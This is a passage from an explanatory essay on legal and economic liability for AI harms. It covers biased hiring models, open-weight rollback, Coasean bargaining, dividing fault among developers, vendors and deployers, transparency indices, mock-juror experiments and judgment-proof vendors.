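| Black applicants, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |

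The two columns come from different jobs, applicants and periods, so the comparison is rough. But if it is approximately right, an employer that replaces the model's judgment with its staff's could make things worse for Black and disabled applicants. Neither column shows what happens when a person reviews a model's ranking, so how much of the bias trained reviewers would correct is uncertain.

Human review is more useful when the reviewer can recognize a mistake from a single answer. A pharmacist can spot an answer that wrongly lists two medicines as safe together, but a biased ranking of one job applicant looks like an ordinary judgment. Review helps the pharmacy only if the pharmacist sees the answer before the customer acts on it.

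### When the weights are public

A developer that releases a model's weights for download gives up the control that OpenAI used to roll back GPT-4o in 2025, because it cannot recall other people's copies. The Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying of that episode that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back."

In the hiring example, suppose the five vendors each run their own copy of an open-weight model, and the developer publishes a repaired version. If only three vendors install it, the bias remains at forty of the hundred employers. The other two vendors may not have heard about the repair, or may have fine-tuned the old version and not want to repeat the work.

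Open release also gives vendors more control. Unlike vendors using an online service, they can edit the model itself, and the model they have tested will not change without their knowledge. That makes a vendor with its own copy more responsible for faults that appear after release. The developer is still best placed to prevent faults it could have found before release, because it cannot fix every copy once people have downloaded the model. If the developer also offers the model through its own online service, it can still correct that version for every customer.

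### The same model at many employers

When many employers use one model, an applicant can face the same error at each one. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants without an interview. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of the people who apply to all five get no interview (0.5 to the fifth power). If all five use the same model, and it always gives the same answer about a given applicant, 50% get no interview.

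Different models can make similar decisions too. Bone and colleagues found that all ten of their models rejected the same applicant 5.6% of the time before post-training and 17.3% afterward. After post-training, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Much of the agreement probably reflected qualifications, which the models had become better at judging, so the overall rate does not measure discrimination. The differences between groups are more worrying, because an older applicant may not escape the bias by applying to an employer that uses another developer's model.

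Human discrimination varies more between employers, so applicants have a better chance of finding one that treats them fairly. Random variation in a model's answers could similarly help borderline candidates, who might be rejected by one employer and accepted by the next. But it would not remove a steady disadvantage for a whole group.

A single employer is also unlikely to discover the problem from its own results. If about half of all applicants get an interview, the number of applicants needed from each group to detect a gap *d* is roughly

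*n* ≈ 3.92 / *d*².

This gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a gap of 2 percentage points, *n* is about 9,800 applicants from each group. Few employers have that many for comparable jobs. If a hundred employers pooled their results, each would need only 98 from each group. For a gap of 12 points, a single employer would need about 270 from each group. The groups would also have to be equally qualified on average, which is often uncertain.

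A vendor or model developer can measure the gap directly, without waiting for real applicants, by running the same résumé under different names, as the researchers did. An employer could do this too if its contract allows, but then a hundred employers would each pay for the same test.

A fix can also go wrong, as happened with the GPT-4o update, which was meant to improve the model's personality. A retrained hiring model could likewise replace one bias with another at all hundred employers on the same day. Vendors therefore need access to the new version and time to test it before their customers start using it.

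## Does pressure on deployers reach the model developer?

In the hiring example, the model developer can fix the problem most cheaply, but the law usually makes somebody else pay. That may not matter, because an employer that loses money because of a biased model will pay more for a better one, and the developer can earn that money by repairing the model. On this view, legislators do not have to identify the least-cost avoider, since the companies will do so themselves.

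### Coase's fence and Hamada's buyers

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) explains the idea with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's farm. Four steers destroy $10 of crops a year, and a fence costs $9 a year. If there is no cheaper way to protect the crops, the rancher builds the fence when he has to pay for the damage, and the farmer builds it when the rancher owes nothing.

The herd is also the same size whether or not the rancher is liable. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. A rancher who is liable keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. A rancher who isn't liable could get up to $3 from the farmer for giving the steer up, so keeping it costs him the same. The law determines whether the rancher or the farmer ends up richer, but Coase concluded that if bargaining is free, the use of the land is "independent of the legal position".

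*Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (Hamada, 1976) is a standard reference for the same argument about products. Suppose an employer would pay $50,000 a year for an unbiased hiring tool (another invented figure). If the employer is liable for $20,000 of expected harm, it will pay at most $30,000 for the biased tool and $46,000 for a repaired one. If the seller is liable instead, the employer will pay up to $50,000 for either tool, and the seller keeps $30,000 or $46,000 after paying the awards. The repair is worth $16,000 to the seller whichever party is liable.

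For this to persuade a developer to repair a biased hiring model, four things have to be true:

- employers or vendors pay for the harm the model causes;
- they know how much of that harm a repair would prevent;
- reaching an agreement costs less than the repair would gain them;
- the developer can charge everyone who benefits.

### Who pays, who knows and what a deal costs

Unlike Coase's farmer, who can negotiate with the rancher, rejected applicants cannot negotiate with the model developer, because most of them don't know that its model ranked them. If no company is liable for discrimination, applicants bear the loss and nobody offers to pay the developer for a repair. Coase's argument therefore applies at best to the choice of which company to hold liable, and only to the part of the harm that the law makes one of them pay for. If half of the harm leads to awards, the repair is worth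 $8,000 to an employer instead of $16,000. If a tenth does, it is worth $1,600, and all hundred employers together would gain only $160,000 from a repair that costs $300,000.

Companies also cannot trade their rights until the law has settled who holds them, as Coase pointed out. Colorado's 2026 Act leaves it unclear whether a vendor that never employs anyone is liable under the state's discrimination laws, and a vendor that thinks it will owe nothing has no reason to pay for a repair.

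The premise about knowledge is the weakest. Most employers have too few applicants to tell a repaired model from a biased one, and they will not pay extra for a difference they can't see. The developer can measure the bias and could publish the results or let an outsider run the test. But a developer whose model does badly would rather do neither, and buyers may not recognize the lack of published results as a sign of bias.

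The cost of bargaining depends on how many contracts the deal needs. The repair prevents $1.6 million of harm for $300,000, a gain of $1.3 million. Divided among a hundred employers, that is $13,000 each, which a few days of lawyers' time on both sides could use up. Five vendors would gain $260,000 each, enough to justify a serious negotiation. Coase accepted that a court's ruling affects the outcome when a bargain would cost more than it gains. *Understanding the problem of social cost*, a guide to his article, notes that he went on to reject as unrealistic the assumption that bargaining costs nothing. Coase's article is therefore a poor authority for the claim that liability never matters.

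### Nineteen employers or one vendor

Suppose all of these problems disappear, so that employers pay for all the harm, know exactly what the repair would do, and can negotiate for free. Each saves $16,000 if the developer repairs the model. Eighteen employers would together save $288,000, which is less than the repair costs, so at least nineteen have to combine for the repair to be worth its cost to them.

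If exactly nineteen do, each pays about $15,790 and comes out $210 ahead. The other eighty-one pay nothing and gain $16,000 each, because the repaired model reaches every customer. Every employer would rather be one of the eighty-one. If all hundred agree to pay $3,000, any one of them can drop out to save the $3,000 and still expect the repair, since the other ninety-nine would still gain by paying for it. The others could threaten to cancel the deal unless everyone pays, but carrying out the threat would cost each of them $13,000.

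A vendor that bears its customers' losses can do better. With twenty customers, it would save $320,000 from the repair and could pay the full $300,000 cost itself. With eighteen, it would save $288,000 and would not pay for the repair. But the larger vendor could also halve the harm with its own fix for $100,000.

| What a vendor with 20 customers does | It spends | Harm it still pays for | Total cost to the vendor |
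|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Pays the developer for the repair alone | $300,000 | $80,000 | $380,000 |
| Makes its own fix | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Shares the repair with one other vendor | $150,000 | $80,000 | $230,000 |
| Shares the repair with all four other vendors | $60,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Lets other vendors pay for the repair | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

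A vendor that pays for the repair alone does better than if it did nothing, but worse than if it made its own fix. Two vendors that can trust each other will buy the repair together. Each vendor would still prefer that the others pay, but five companies are much more likely to reach an agreement than a hundred.

Colorado's 2026 Act voids a vendor's promise to cover an employer's liability under the state's discrimination laws, so a vendor there would have to be liable itself to bear the loss. The ban does not stop anyone from paying for a repair, because that is not a promise to cover another company's liability.

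The developer could also end the free riding by selling the repaired model as a separate version, so that employers that didn't pay would keep the biased one. Sixty buyers at $5,000 a year would cover the cost. Software companies normally charge for improvements this way, and this option is the best reply to the calculation about nineteen employers. But the developer would be advertising that its ordinary model discriminates, and applicants could use the price list as evidence.

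### Why a fixed loss cannot be divided well

If bargaining fails, a court or legislature might divide the loss so that everybody has a reason to be careful. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why this is difficult. When a team shares a result that depends on every member's effort, each member gets only part of the benefit of working harder, and so works too little.

The same reasoning applies to a loss. Suppose the developer pays 60% of the harm and the vendor 40%. Another dollar of precaution is worth spending if it prevents more than a dollar of harm. But the developer gets back only 60 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, so it stops when another dollar would prevent less than $1.67. The vendor stops at $2.50. In general, a party that pays a share *s* stops when its last dollar prevents 1/*s* dollars of harm. For everyone to take the right amount of care, each share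 would have to equal one:

*s*₁ = *s*₂ = … = *s*ₙ = 1, although *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1.

Both conditions can hold only if there is a single party. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border calls this short argument a "Fake Proof" because it covers only rules under which the shares change smoothly. He then gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps.

The result applies to precautions that a company can increase gradually, such as testing. It is less of an obstacle in the hiring example, where the developer either makes the repair or doesn't, and will make it for any share above 18.75%. It matters more for the pharmacy's assistant, where the developer, the vendor and the pharmacy may all need to act.

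Holmstrom proposed bringing in an outsider who could collect more or less than the team's result. The law could do this by making each company pay for all the harm its own conduct adds. Two careless companies might then pay $2 million in total for $1 million of harm, with half going to the victims and half to the state. Regulators' fines added to damages can have a similar effect, but they would have to be about as large as the harm, and the fines in the statutes are not designed to match it.

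### What a standard of care adds

A negligence rule avoids the problem without collecting anything extra. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) compares ways of dividing damages under negligence and strict liability. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) summarizes the results using an example of two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. Each firm profits from dumping, and every additional ton does more damage than the one before.

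Suppose a court limits each firm's dumping to the level that is best for society, and a firm that exceeds its limit is liable for the extra damage. If one firm stays within its limit, the other would have to pay for all of the extra damage from exceeding its own. That would be more than it earns from the extra dumping, so it stays within its limit too. The firms also cannot both gain by exceeding their limits, because together they would owe more than their combined extra profit. When both stay within their limits, neither has to pay, so there is no loss to divide between them.

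This works only if liability is joint and several. If each firm pays only its proportionate share, a careless firm pays for just part of the extra damage, so it dumps too much. The rest is assigned to a careful firm, from which the victim cannot collect. Under strict liability, Kornhauser and Revesz found too much dumping with both rules, because each firm's extra waste also increases what the other owes.

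In the hiring example, suppose a court decides that reasonable care requires the developer to repair the model and that the vendors and employers have done all they should. A developer that refuses is responsible for $1.6 million of avoidable harm. It will make the $300,000 repair if it has to pay for all of that harm, but if the court assigns it only 15%, it owes $240,000 and saves money by not repairing the model. Colorado's 2026 Act carries this risk because it requires courts to divide fault in proportion and creates no joint and several liability, unless the court assigns most of the fault to the developer as the only careless company.

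Kornhauser and Revesz assumed that the court sets the standard correctly and that both firms can pay. The first assumption is hard to meet for AI. A court would need to know that the repair was possible, what it would have cost and how much bias it would have removed, and the developer has most of that information.

### A developer that can raise its price

Economists have recently built formal models of AI supply chains, in which bargaining and law work together. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with it, decides on safety investments of its own, and finally competes for consumers. Accidents cost only the firms money, and a firm's costs per unit of output are

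*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the safety data the provider collects, *k* is the data the firm collects, *b* is how much accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's general data fits a firm's needs less well. If it is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own.

A safer model saves money for each firm that deploys it, and the developer receives part of that saving through a higher fee. With a flat subscription, the developer's bargaining power sets its share. In the hiring example, a developer that could capture a fifth of the $1.6 million in savings would earn $320,000, which would be enough for it to make the repair.

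Firms can't free ride here because each must pay for access to the whole model or do without it. A milder version of the problem remains, because the provider keeps only part of what it saves its customers and may therefore invest too little. Together, the firms would pay more for a safer model, but they negotiate separately, which prevents this. Some of the provider's investment also replaces what the firms would have spent, so total safety rises only once the provider does more than they would have done by themselves.

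The article then considers making the provider liable. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and investment and profits stay the same. This is Coase's conclusion again, and it depends on similar conditions. The total liability must not change, the companies must know what accidents cost, and they must be able to negotiate over both the fee and the firm's own precautions. The last condition is not met when a developer offers thousands of customers the same terms, because it does not negotiate with each of them about testing.

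Moving liability can easily change the total amount as well. A victim who can sue the developer may get evidence, or reach a company with more money, and so recover more. The article treats additional liability separately and finds that it raises the return on safety but also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces how much the companies can usefully invest. Investment increases if most of the new cost comes from accidents that safety work can prevent, but it can fall if the accidents happen however safe the model is.

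### A doctor who can stop using the tool

In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) studied a customer with no power to negotiate. A 2024 US federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. It covers the algorithms' developers only if they receive federal money too. An executive order has since told agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules of this type, but the rule was still in force in October 2026.

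In the paper's model, a company first chooses how accurate its tool will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because there is less data on them. A doctor who knows both accuracy levels then decides whether to use the tool for each patient, and the company earns a fixed fee for each use. If the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, the doctor may be liable, but the company never is.

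The doctor responds to liability by using the tool less for disadvantaged patients, the group the rule is meant to protect, so the company loses fees. Improving accuracy for those patients now increases use more than it would have without liability, because it lowers the doctor's risk as well as helping the patient. The company therefore invests more in accuracy for them. If the liability is high enough, the company switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups, which in this model removes the doctor's liability altogether.

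The table gives liability as a percentage of the benefit of the right treatment. It applies the paper's formulas to one set of values: the groups are equal in size, accuracy costs twice as much to improve for the disadvantaged group, and each use has almost no net cost.

| Doctor's liability | Accuracy for advantaged patients | Accuracy for disadvantaged patients | Disadvantaged patients for whom the doctor uses the tool |
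|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 73% | 46.0% |
| 9% | 96% | 75% | 45.7% |
| 15% | 96% | 76% | 45.8% |
| 16% or more | 81% | 81% | 61.3% |

With these values, use falls slightly and then recovers, while accuracy for the disadvantaged group slowly improves. Most of the change comes when the company switches designs, which also makes the tool much less accurate for advantaged patients. Luan and colleagues show that requiring equal accuracy can even leave both groups worse off, partly because doctors who earn money from each use may then rely on the tool too much. Their main results also hold when the company sets its own price.

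So pressure on a deployer can reach a developer without any negotiation, as long as the developer loses income when the deployer uses its system less. Luan and colleagues mention hiring tools as a similar case. But an employer has less freedom than the doctor, because it can hardly use a ranking tool for some applicants and not for others. It has to keep the tool or drop it, and a developer that charges a flat subscription will lose income only if employers drop it.

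### A minimum standard that lets the developer relax

The EU AI Act will also put pressure on vendors of hiring tools by requiring them to meet a standard before they sell. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a low standard of this kind can make products less safe if it applies only to the company that adapts the model.

Their model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist that builds on its work. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the technology, and the specialist can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and each additional step in safety costs more than the last. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

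The next table gives an example of the paper's simplest case, in which both companies have the same costs. The example assumes that they split the revenue equally and uses arbitrary units.

| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
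| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, a developer that contributes nothing ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. With a standard of 0.40, the developer knows the specialist has to reach 0.40 anyway, so it can save its own costs and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level. As a result, the specialist makes less profit and the product is less safe than if there were no standard.

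Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version of their model that covers only safety, some weak standard always backfires in this way, however the companies split the revenue, unless one company takes all of it. A standard at or above the level the companies would have reached on their own cannot backfire, but in this example it leaves the specialist with no profit. Standards for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each would have promised more effort if it could have relied on the other, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could be why some companies call for regulation.

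### Why the results differ

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also examines minimum standards for the firms that use a model, and finds that they never lead the provider to invest less in safety. According to the article, this result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because they use simpler cost assumptions and do not model competition and bargaining directly.

The most important difference seems to be when the companies set the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split the revenue before the developer does its work. If the developer then does less, the specialist pays to make up the gap and cannot renegotiate. In the other article, the companies negotiate the fee after the provider has invested. A provider that does less leaves its customers with higher costs, so they pay it less.

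| | When the companies settle the price | Pressure on the customer | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | After the developer invests | Liability or a minimum standard | Invests at least as much, provided customers keep using the model |
| Luan and colleagues | In advance, but for each use | Liability | Improves accuracy for the group that creates the liability |
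| Laufer and colleagues | Before the developer invests | A minimum standard | Invests less if the standard is weak |

In all three, the developer's behavior depends on whether its care still affects its income. A vendor with a long fixed-price contract is closer to the situation Laufer and colleagues describe. A vendor that renegotiates every year, or that pays per use and can easily switch models, has more influence over the developer.

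The warning about weak standards applies only partly to the EU AI Act. The Act has a similar structure, since it puts the main duties for a hiring tool on the tool's vendor and requires little more than documentation from most model developers. But a developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses will not abandon its safety work because hiring vendors have to test for bias, though it might stop work that only those vendors need, such as checking how the model ranks résumés. The warning also concerns minimum standards, and a vendor that has to pay for any discrimination that remains after it meets the minimum still gains from a better model.

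All three models assume that customers know how safe the technology is. Their conclusions are therefore more optimistic than the hiring example justifies, because a vendor or doctor who can't see a bias won't bargain over it or stop using the tool. The models also leave out most of what makes lawsuits uncertain.

### Signs from the models on sale

The models show how a developer could respond to its customers' liability, but they don't measure how much any developer has responded. Luan and colleagues leave measuring real changes in use and design to future research.

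The hiring experiments offer some indirect evidence that pressure on deployers reaches developers. Employers have long been liable for racial discrimination, so their concerns may have helped end the preference for White candidates that Gao and colleagues found in OpenAI's 2023 model. Bad publicity, the developers' own values and general improvements in training could explain the change equally well.

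The results for age and disability are harder to reconcile with strong pressure from customers. Employers can also be sued for discriminating against older and disabled applicants, so if that risk guided how developers train their models, bias against these groups should have shrunk. Yet in the studies by Wang, Bone and their colleagues, the developers' post-training worked against both groups. The researchers tested mostly open-weight models, whose developers may earn nothing from the employers that use them. Companies that sell access to their models could be more responsive to pressure from employers.

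## When fault cannot be traced or the party at fault cannot pay

Joint and several liability works as Kornhauser and Revesz described only if the court can tell who was careless and the companies can pay. With an AI product, a victim may not be able to show whether the harm came from the model, the vendor's instructions or the deployer's settings, and the company most at fault may be a small vendor with little money.

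Doubt about who caused the harm weakens incentives just as a low share of the loss does. If a court would assign a model developer 40% of the fault, but victims can prove its part in only one case in four, the developer expects to pay about 10% of the harm. That is too little to make the repair worthwhile in the hiring example, where the developer had to bear more than 18.75%.

### Three causes of one answer

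Suppose the pharmacy's assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe together. The model developer had recently released an update that made the model more likely to confuse the two. The vendor had given the model standing instructions to keep its answers short, so it left out a warning. The pharmacy had switched off a setting that passes questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist.

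Investigators could ask the question again, changing these things one at a time. They would have to repeat each test many times because a model's answers vary randomly. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a dangerous answer reaches the customer in 80 of 1,000 runs under the original conditions. That number falls to 10 with the previous version of the model (88% fewer), to 20 without the instruction to be brief (75% fewer), and to 5 with the pharmacy's setting switched on (94% fewer). These reductions add up to more than 250%, so a court can't use them as shares of the fault.

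Even with perfect evidence about causes, the court would still have to decide what each company ought to have done. That depends largely on what each one knew, and the evidence of that is scattered among the companies.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The model version in use, and a working copy of it | Model developer | Whether an update introduced the fault |
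| Results of tests before release | Model developer and vendor | Whether either company knew about the fault or could have found it |
| Standing instructions, filters and any documents the system looked up | Vendor | Whether the product caused the fault or made it worse |
| The customer's question and the full answer | Vendor or deployer | What the system actually told the customer |
| Settings, staff reviews and complaints | Deployer | Whether the deployer weakened a safeguard or ignored a warning |

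One missing record can make the others much less useful. If the developer has retired the old version of the model, nobody can rerun the question on it. If the vendor kept the answer but not the instructions in force that day, investigators can't tell whether the instructions affected it.

A company can gain by keeping poor records, because a victim who can't prove the company's part in the harm may collect nothing from it. The EU's disclosure orders and presumptions reduce this problem in product liability cases. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A vendor would then have a reason to keep logs, since its insurer might delay payment without them. But the forensic investigators would still need help from the model developer, which isn't a party to the vendor's policy.

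### What model developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 items of information, with one point for each item a company disclosed. The average score in this third edition was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46 (one passage gives 43), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

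Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) summarizes a fall in transparency scores, but part of that fall comes from a harder test. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. Also, only seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

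A few individual items matter more than the total for tracing fault. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI don't disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for a vendor to be sure which model it was using. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM also released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

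Wan and colleagues point out that a company that publishes risks could face more lawsuits. Liability may therefore discourage companies from disclosing information that victims need, unless the law requires them to disclose it. The developers IBM and Writer say they also lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes.

The index measures what companies make public. A developer with a low score may keep excellent records and share them with customers under contract, and a court could order it to produce them. But someone deciding whether to sue has only the public information.

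### What agent makers disclose

Fault is harder to trace with AI agents because they take many steps and use other companies' tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Of its 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, 135 were empty because no public information was found. Agents that automate business tasks had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

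Ten of the agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning. Another six summarize their reasoning but show no detailed record of the tools they used. For many business agents, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. The makers of 25 agents publish no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries.

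HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates. The platform automatically selects an OpenAI model, while the customer fills in the instructions and decides whether the agent needs approval before it acts. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user", and neither party can fully see what the other contributed.

People outside the chain may not know whose agent harmed them. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and addresses that a website can check, and six look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to attach a digital signature to each request, which would let a website owner prove where the request came from. If another agent damages a site, the owner might be unable to identify anyone to sue.

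### How mock jurors divided fault

In many American cases, a jury would have to turn this evidence into percentages. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, whom they recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, and the victim in each case had lost $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of his recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
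- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- An AI system deleted a shop's data while fixing another business's website on the same server.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that built and supplied it, and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

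In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of going entirely to the company. This count includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, for example from 10%, 40% and 35% to 12%, 47% and 41%. When the researchers allowed for such scaling, the victim or user still gained blame in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). A victim who is assigned more blame usually receives less compensation.

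The participants did pay attention to causes. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the AI company played no part in causing the harm. Among the participants the researchers later used to test joint and several liability, 44 of 52 verdicts in the kidnapping case and 49 of 54 in the diet case assigned the company no fault. On average, participants assigned the victim 64% of the fault in the diet case and 41% in the deleted-data case, although the researchers had written both cases to suggest about 50%.

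The size of each party's share of fault was much harder to predict than how the parties would rank. When a participant thought one party had more duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when a participant judged two parties to be alike in these respects, the two shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. A company can perhaps foresee that a jury will blame it more than its customer, but not whether it will owe 30% or 60%. Under Colorado's 2026 Act, that difference could decide whether a repair saves the company more than it costs.

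Finally, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they typed. Two-thirds of them learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 1% of fault that triggers joint and several liability. Few people changed their findings. In the group with threshold rules, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that learned rules without one.

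None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it would owe everything, and justified the change with a new assumption about what the company had told its user.

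Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims collect. Their evidence is encouraging but limited. They estimated that joint and several liability alone produced an increase of 0.6 points, but the interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect is possible. The participants also decided without the discussion that a real jury has. Because one company both built and supplied the AI in every case, the experiment doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a model developer, a vendor and an employer.

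### A $1,000,000 award when the vendor is insolvent

Suppose a court awards $1,000,000 to a group of rejected applicants who were not at fault. It assigns 20% of the fault to the model developer, 50% to the vendor and 30% to the employer. The vendor is insolvent and has no insurance.

| Payment rule | Model developer pays | Employer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
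| Joint and several liability, missing share split by fault | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, missing share split equally | $450,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, where the developer pays first and can recover only the employer's own share | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a company with more than half of the fault | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

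To split the missing $500,000 by fault, the court compares the shares of fault of the two companies that can pay. The developer's share is 20% and the employer's is 30%, so the developer covers two-fifths of the gap and the employer three-fifths. Nguyen and colleagues report that American law splits a missing share by fault much more often than equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% because the other parties at fault were insolvent. A victim who was partly at fault may also have to absorb some of the gap.

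Some states have adopted the last rule in the table as a compromise. It protects victims when a company with a small share of the fault can't pay, because they can collect the full award from the company with most of the fault. It doesn't help here because no company has more than half of the fault. Even if the vendor's share were 51%, the victims would gain only the right to collect the full award from a company that has no money.

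Joint and several liability makes the developer pay for twice its share of the fault, but proportionate liability leaves applicants who did nothing wrong with only half of their compensation.

The choice can also determine whether the developer repairs its model. In the hiring example, the yearly harm is $2 million. If half of that harm leads to awards, the shares of fault are the same as here, and all five vendors are insolvent, the developer bears 10% of the harm under proportionate liability. The $300,000 repair would then save it $160,000, so it isn't worth making. If the court instead splits the missing share by fault, the developer bears 20% and the repair saves it $320,000, more than it costs. Developers and employers would also have a reason to avoid vendors that can't pay their share, or to require them to buy insurance.

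### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

An insolvent vendor cannot fully compensate victims, and its lack of money can also affect how it behaves before anyone is hurt. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

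Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *L* the harm it would do. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. A company that is strictly liable but has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, instead minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*,

provided it cares only about its average costs. The less it owns, the less it gains from preventing an accident.

Suppose a vendor's product has a 20% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm if it isn't tested. Basic testing costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 10%, while thorough testing costs $60,000 and cuts it to 4%. Thorough testing is best for society, because its cost and the remaining expected harm add up to $100,000, compared with $120,000 for basic testing and $200,000 for none. The next table shows what the vendor would choose, assuming the cost of testing doesn't reduce the assets available for damages.

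| Vendor's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | No testing | No testing |
| $300,000 | Basic testing | Basic testing |
| $500,000 | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
| $1,000,000 | Thorough testing | Thorough testing |

The two rules lead the vendor with $500,000 to different choices. Under strict liability, thorough testing costs $60,000 and leaves a 4% chance of losing everything, for an expected total of $80,000. The vendor therefore chooses basic testing, which has an expected total of $70,000. Under negligence, a vendor that tests thoroughly owes nothing, so it chooses thorough testing and spends only $60,000. Shavell found that negligence has this advantage in general, but it depends on the court recognizing proper care. For AI, missing records are again a problem here.

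A company with few assets may also start an activity that it should leave alone. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. Similarly, a small vendor might sell an AI medical assistant that larger companies consider too risky. Large companies can create the same problem by putting a risky product into a subsidiary that owns very little.

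Insurance could restore the vendor's incentive to be careful if the insurer checked the vendor's precautions, but vendors with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise not have to pay. The law can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance, remedies that Shavell (2005) later analyzed. Such a requirement also helps victims collect, but it would keep some small vendors out of the market, including careful ones that can't afford the premium.

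### Making the manufacturer cover the shortfall

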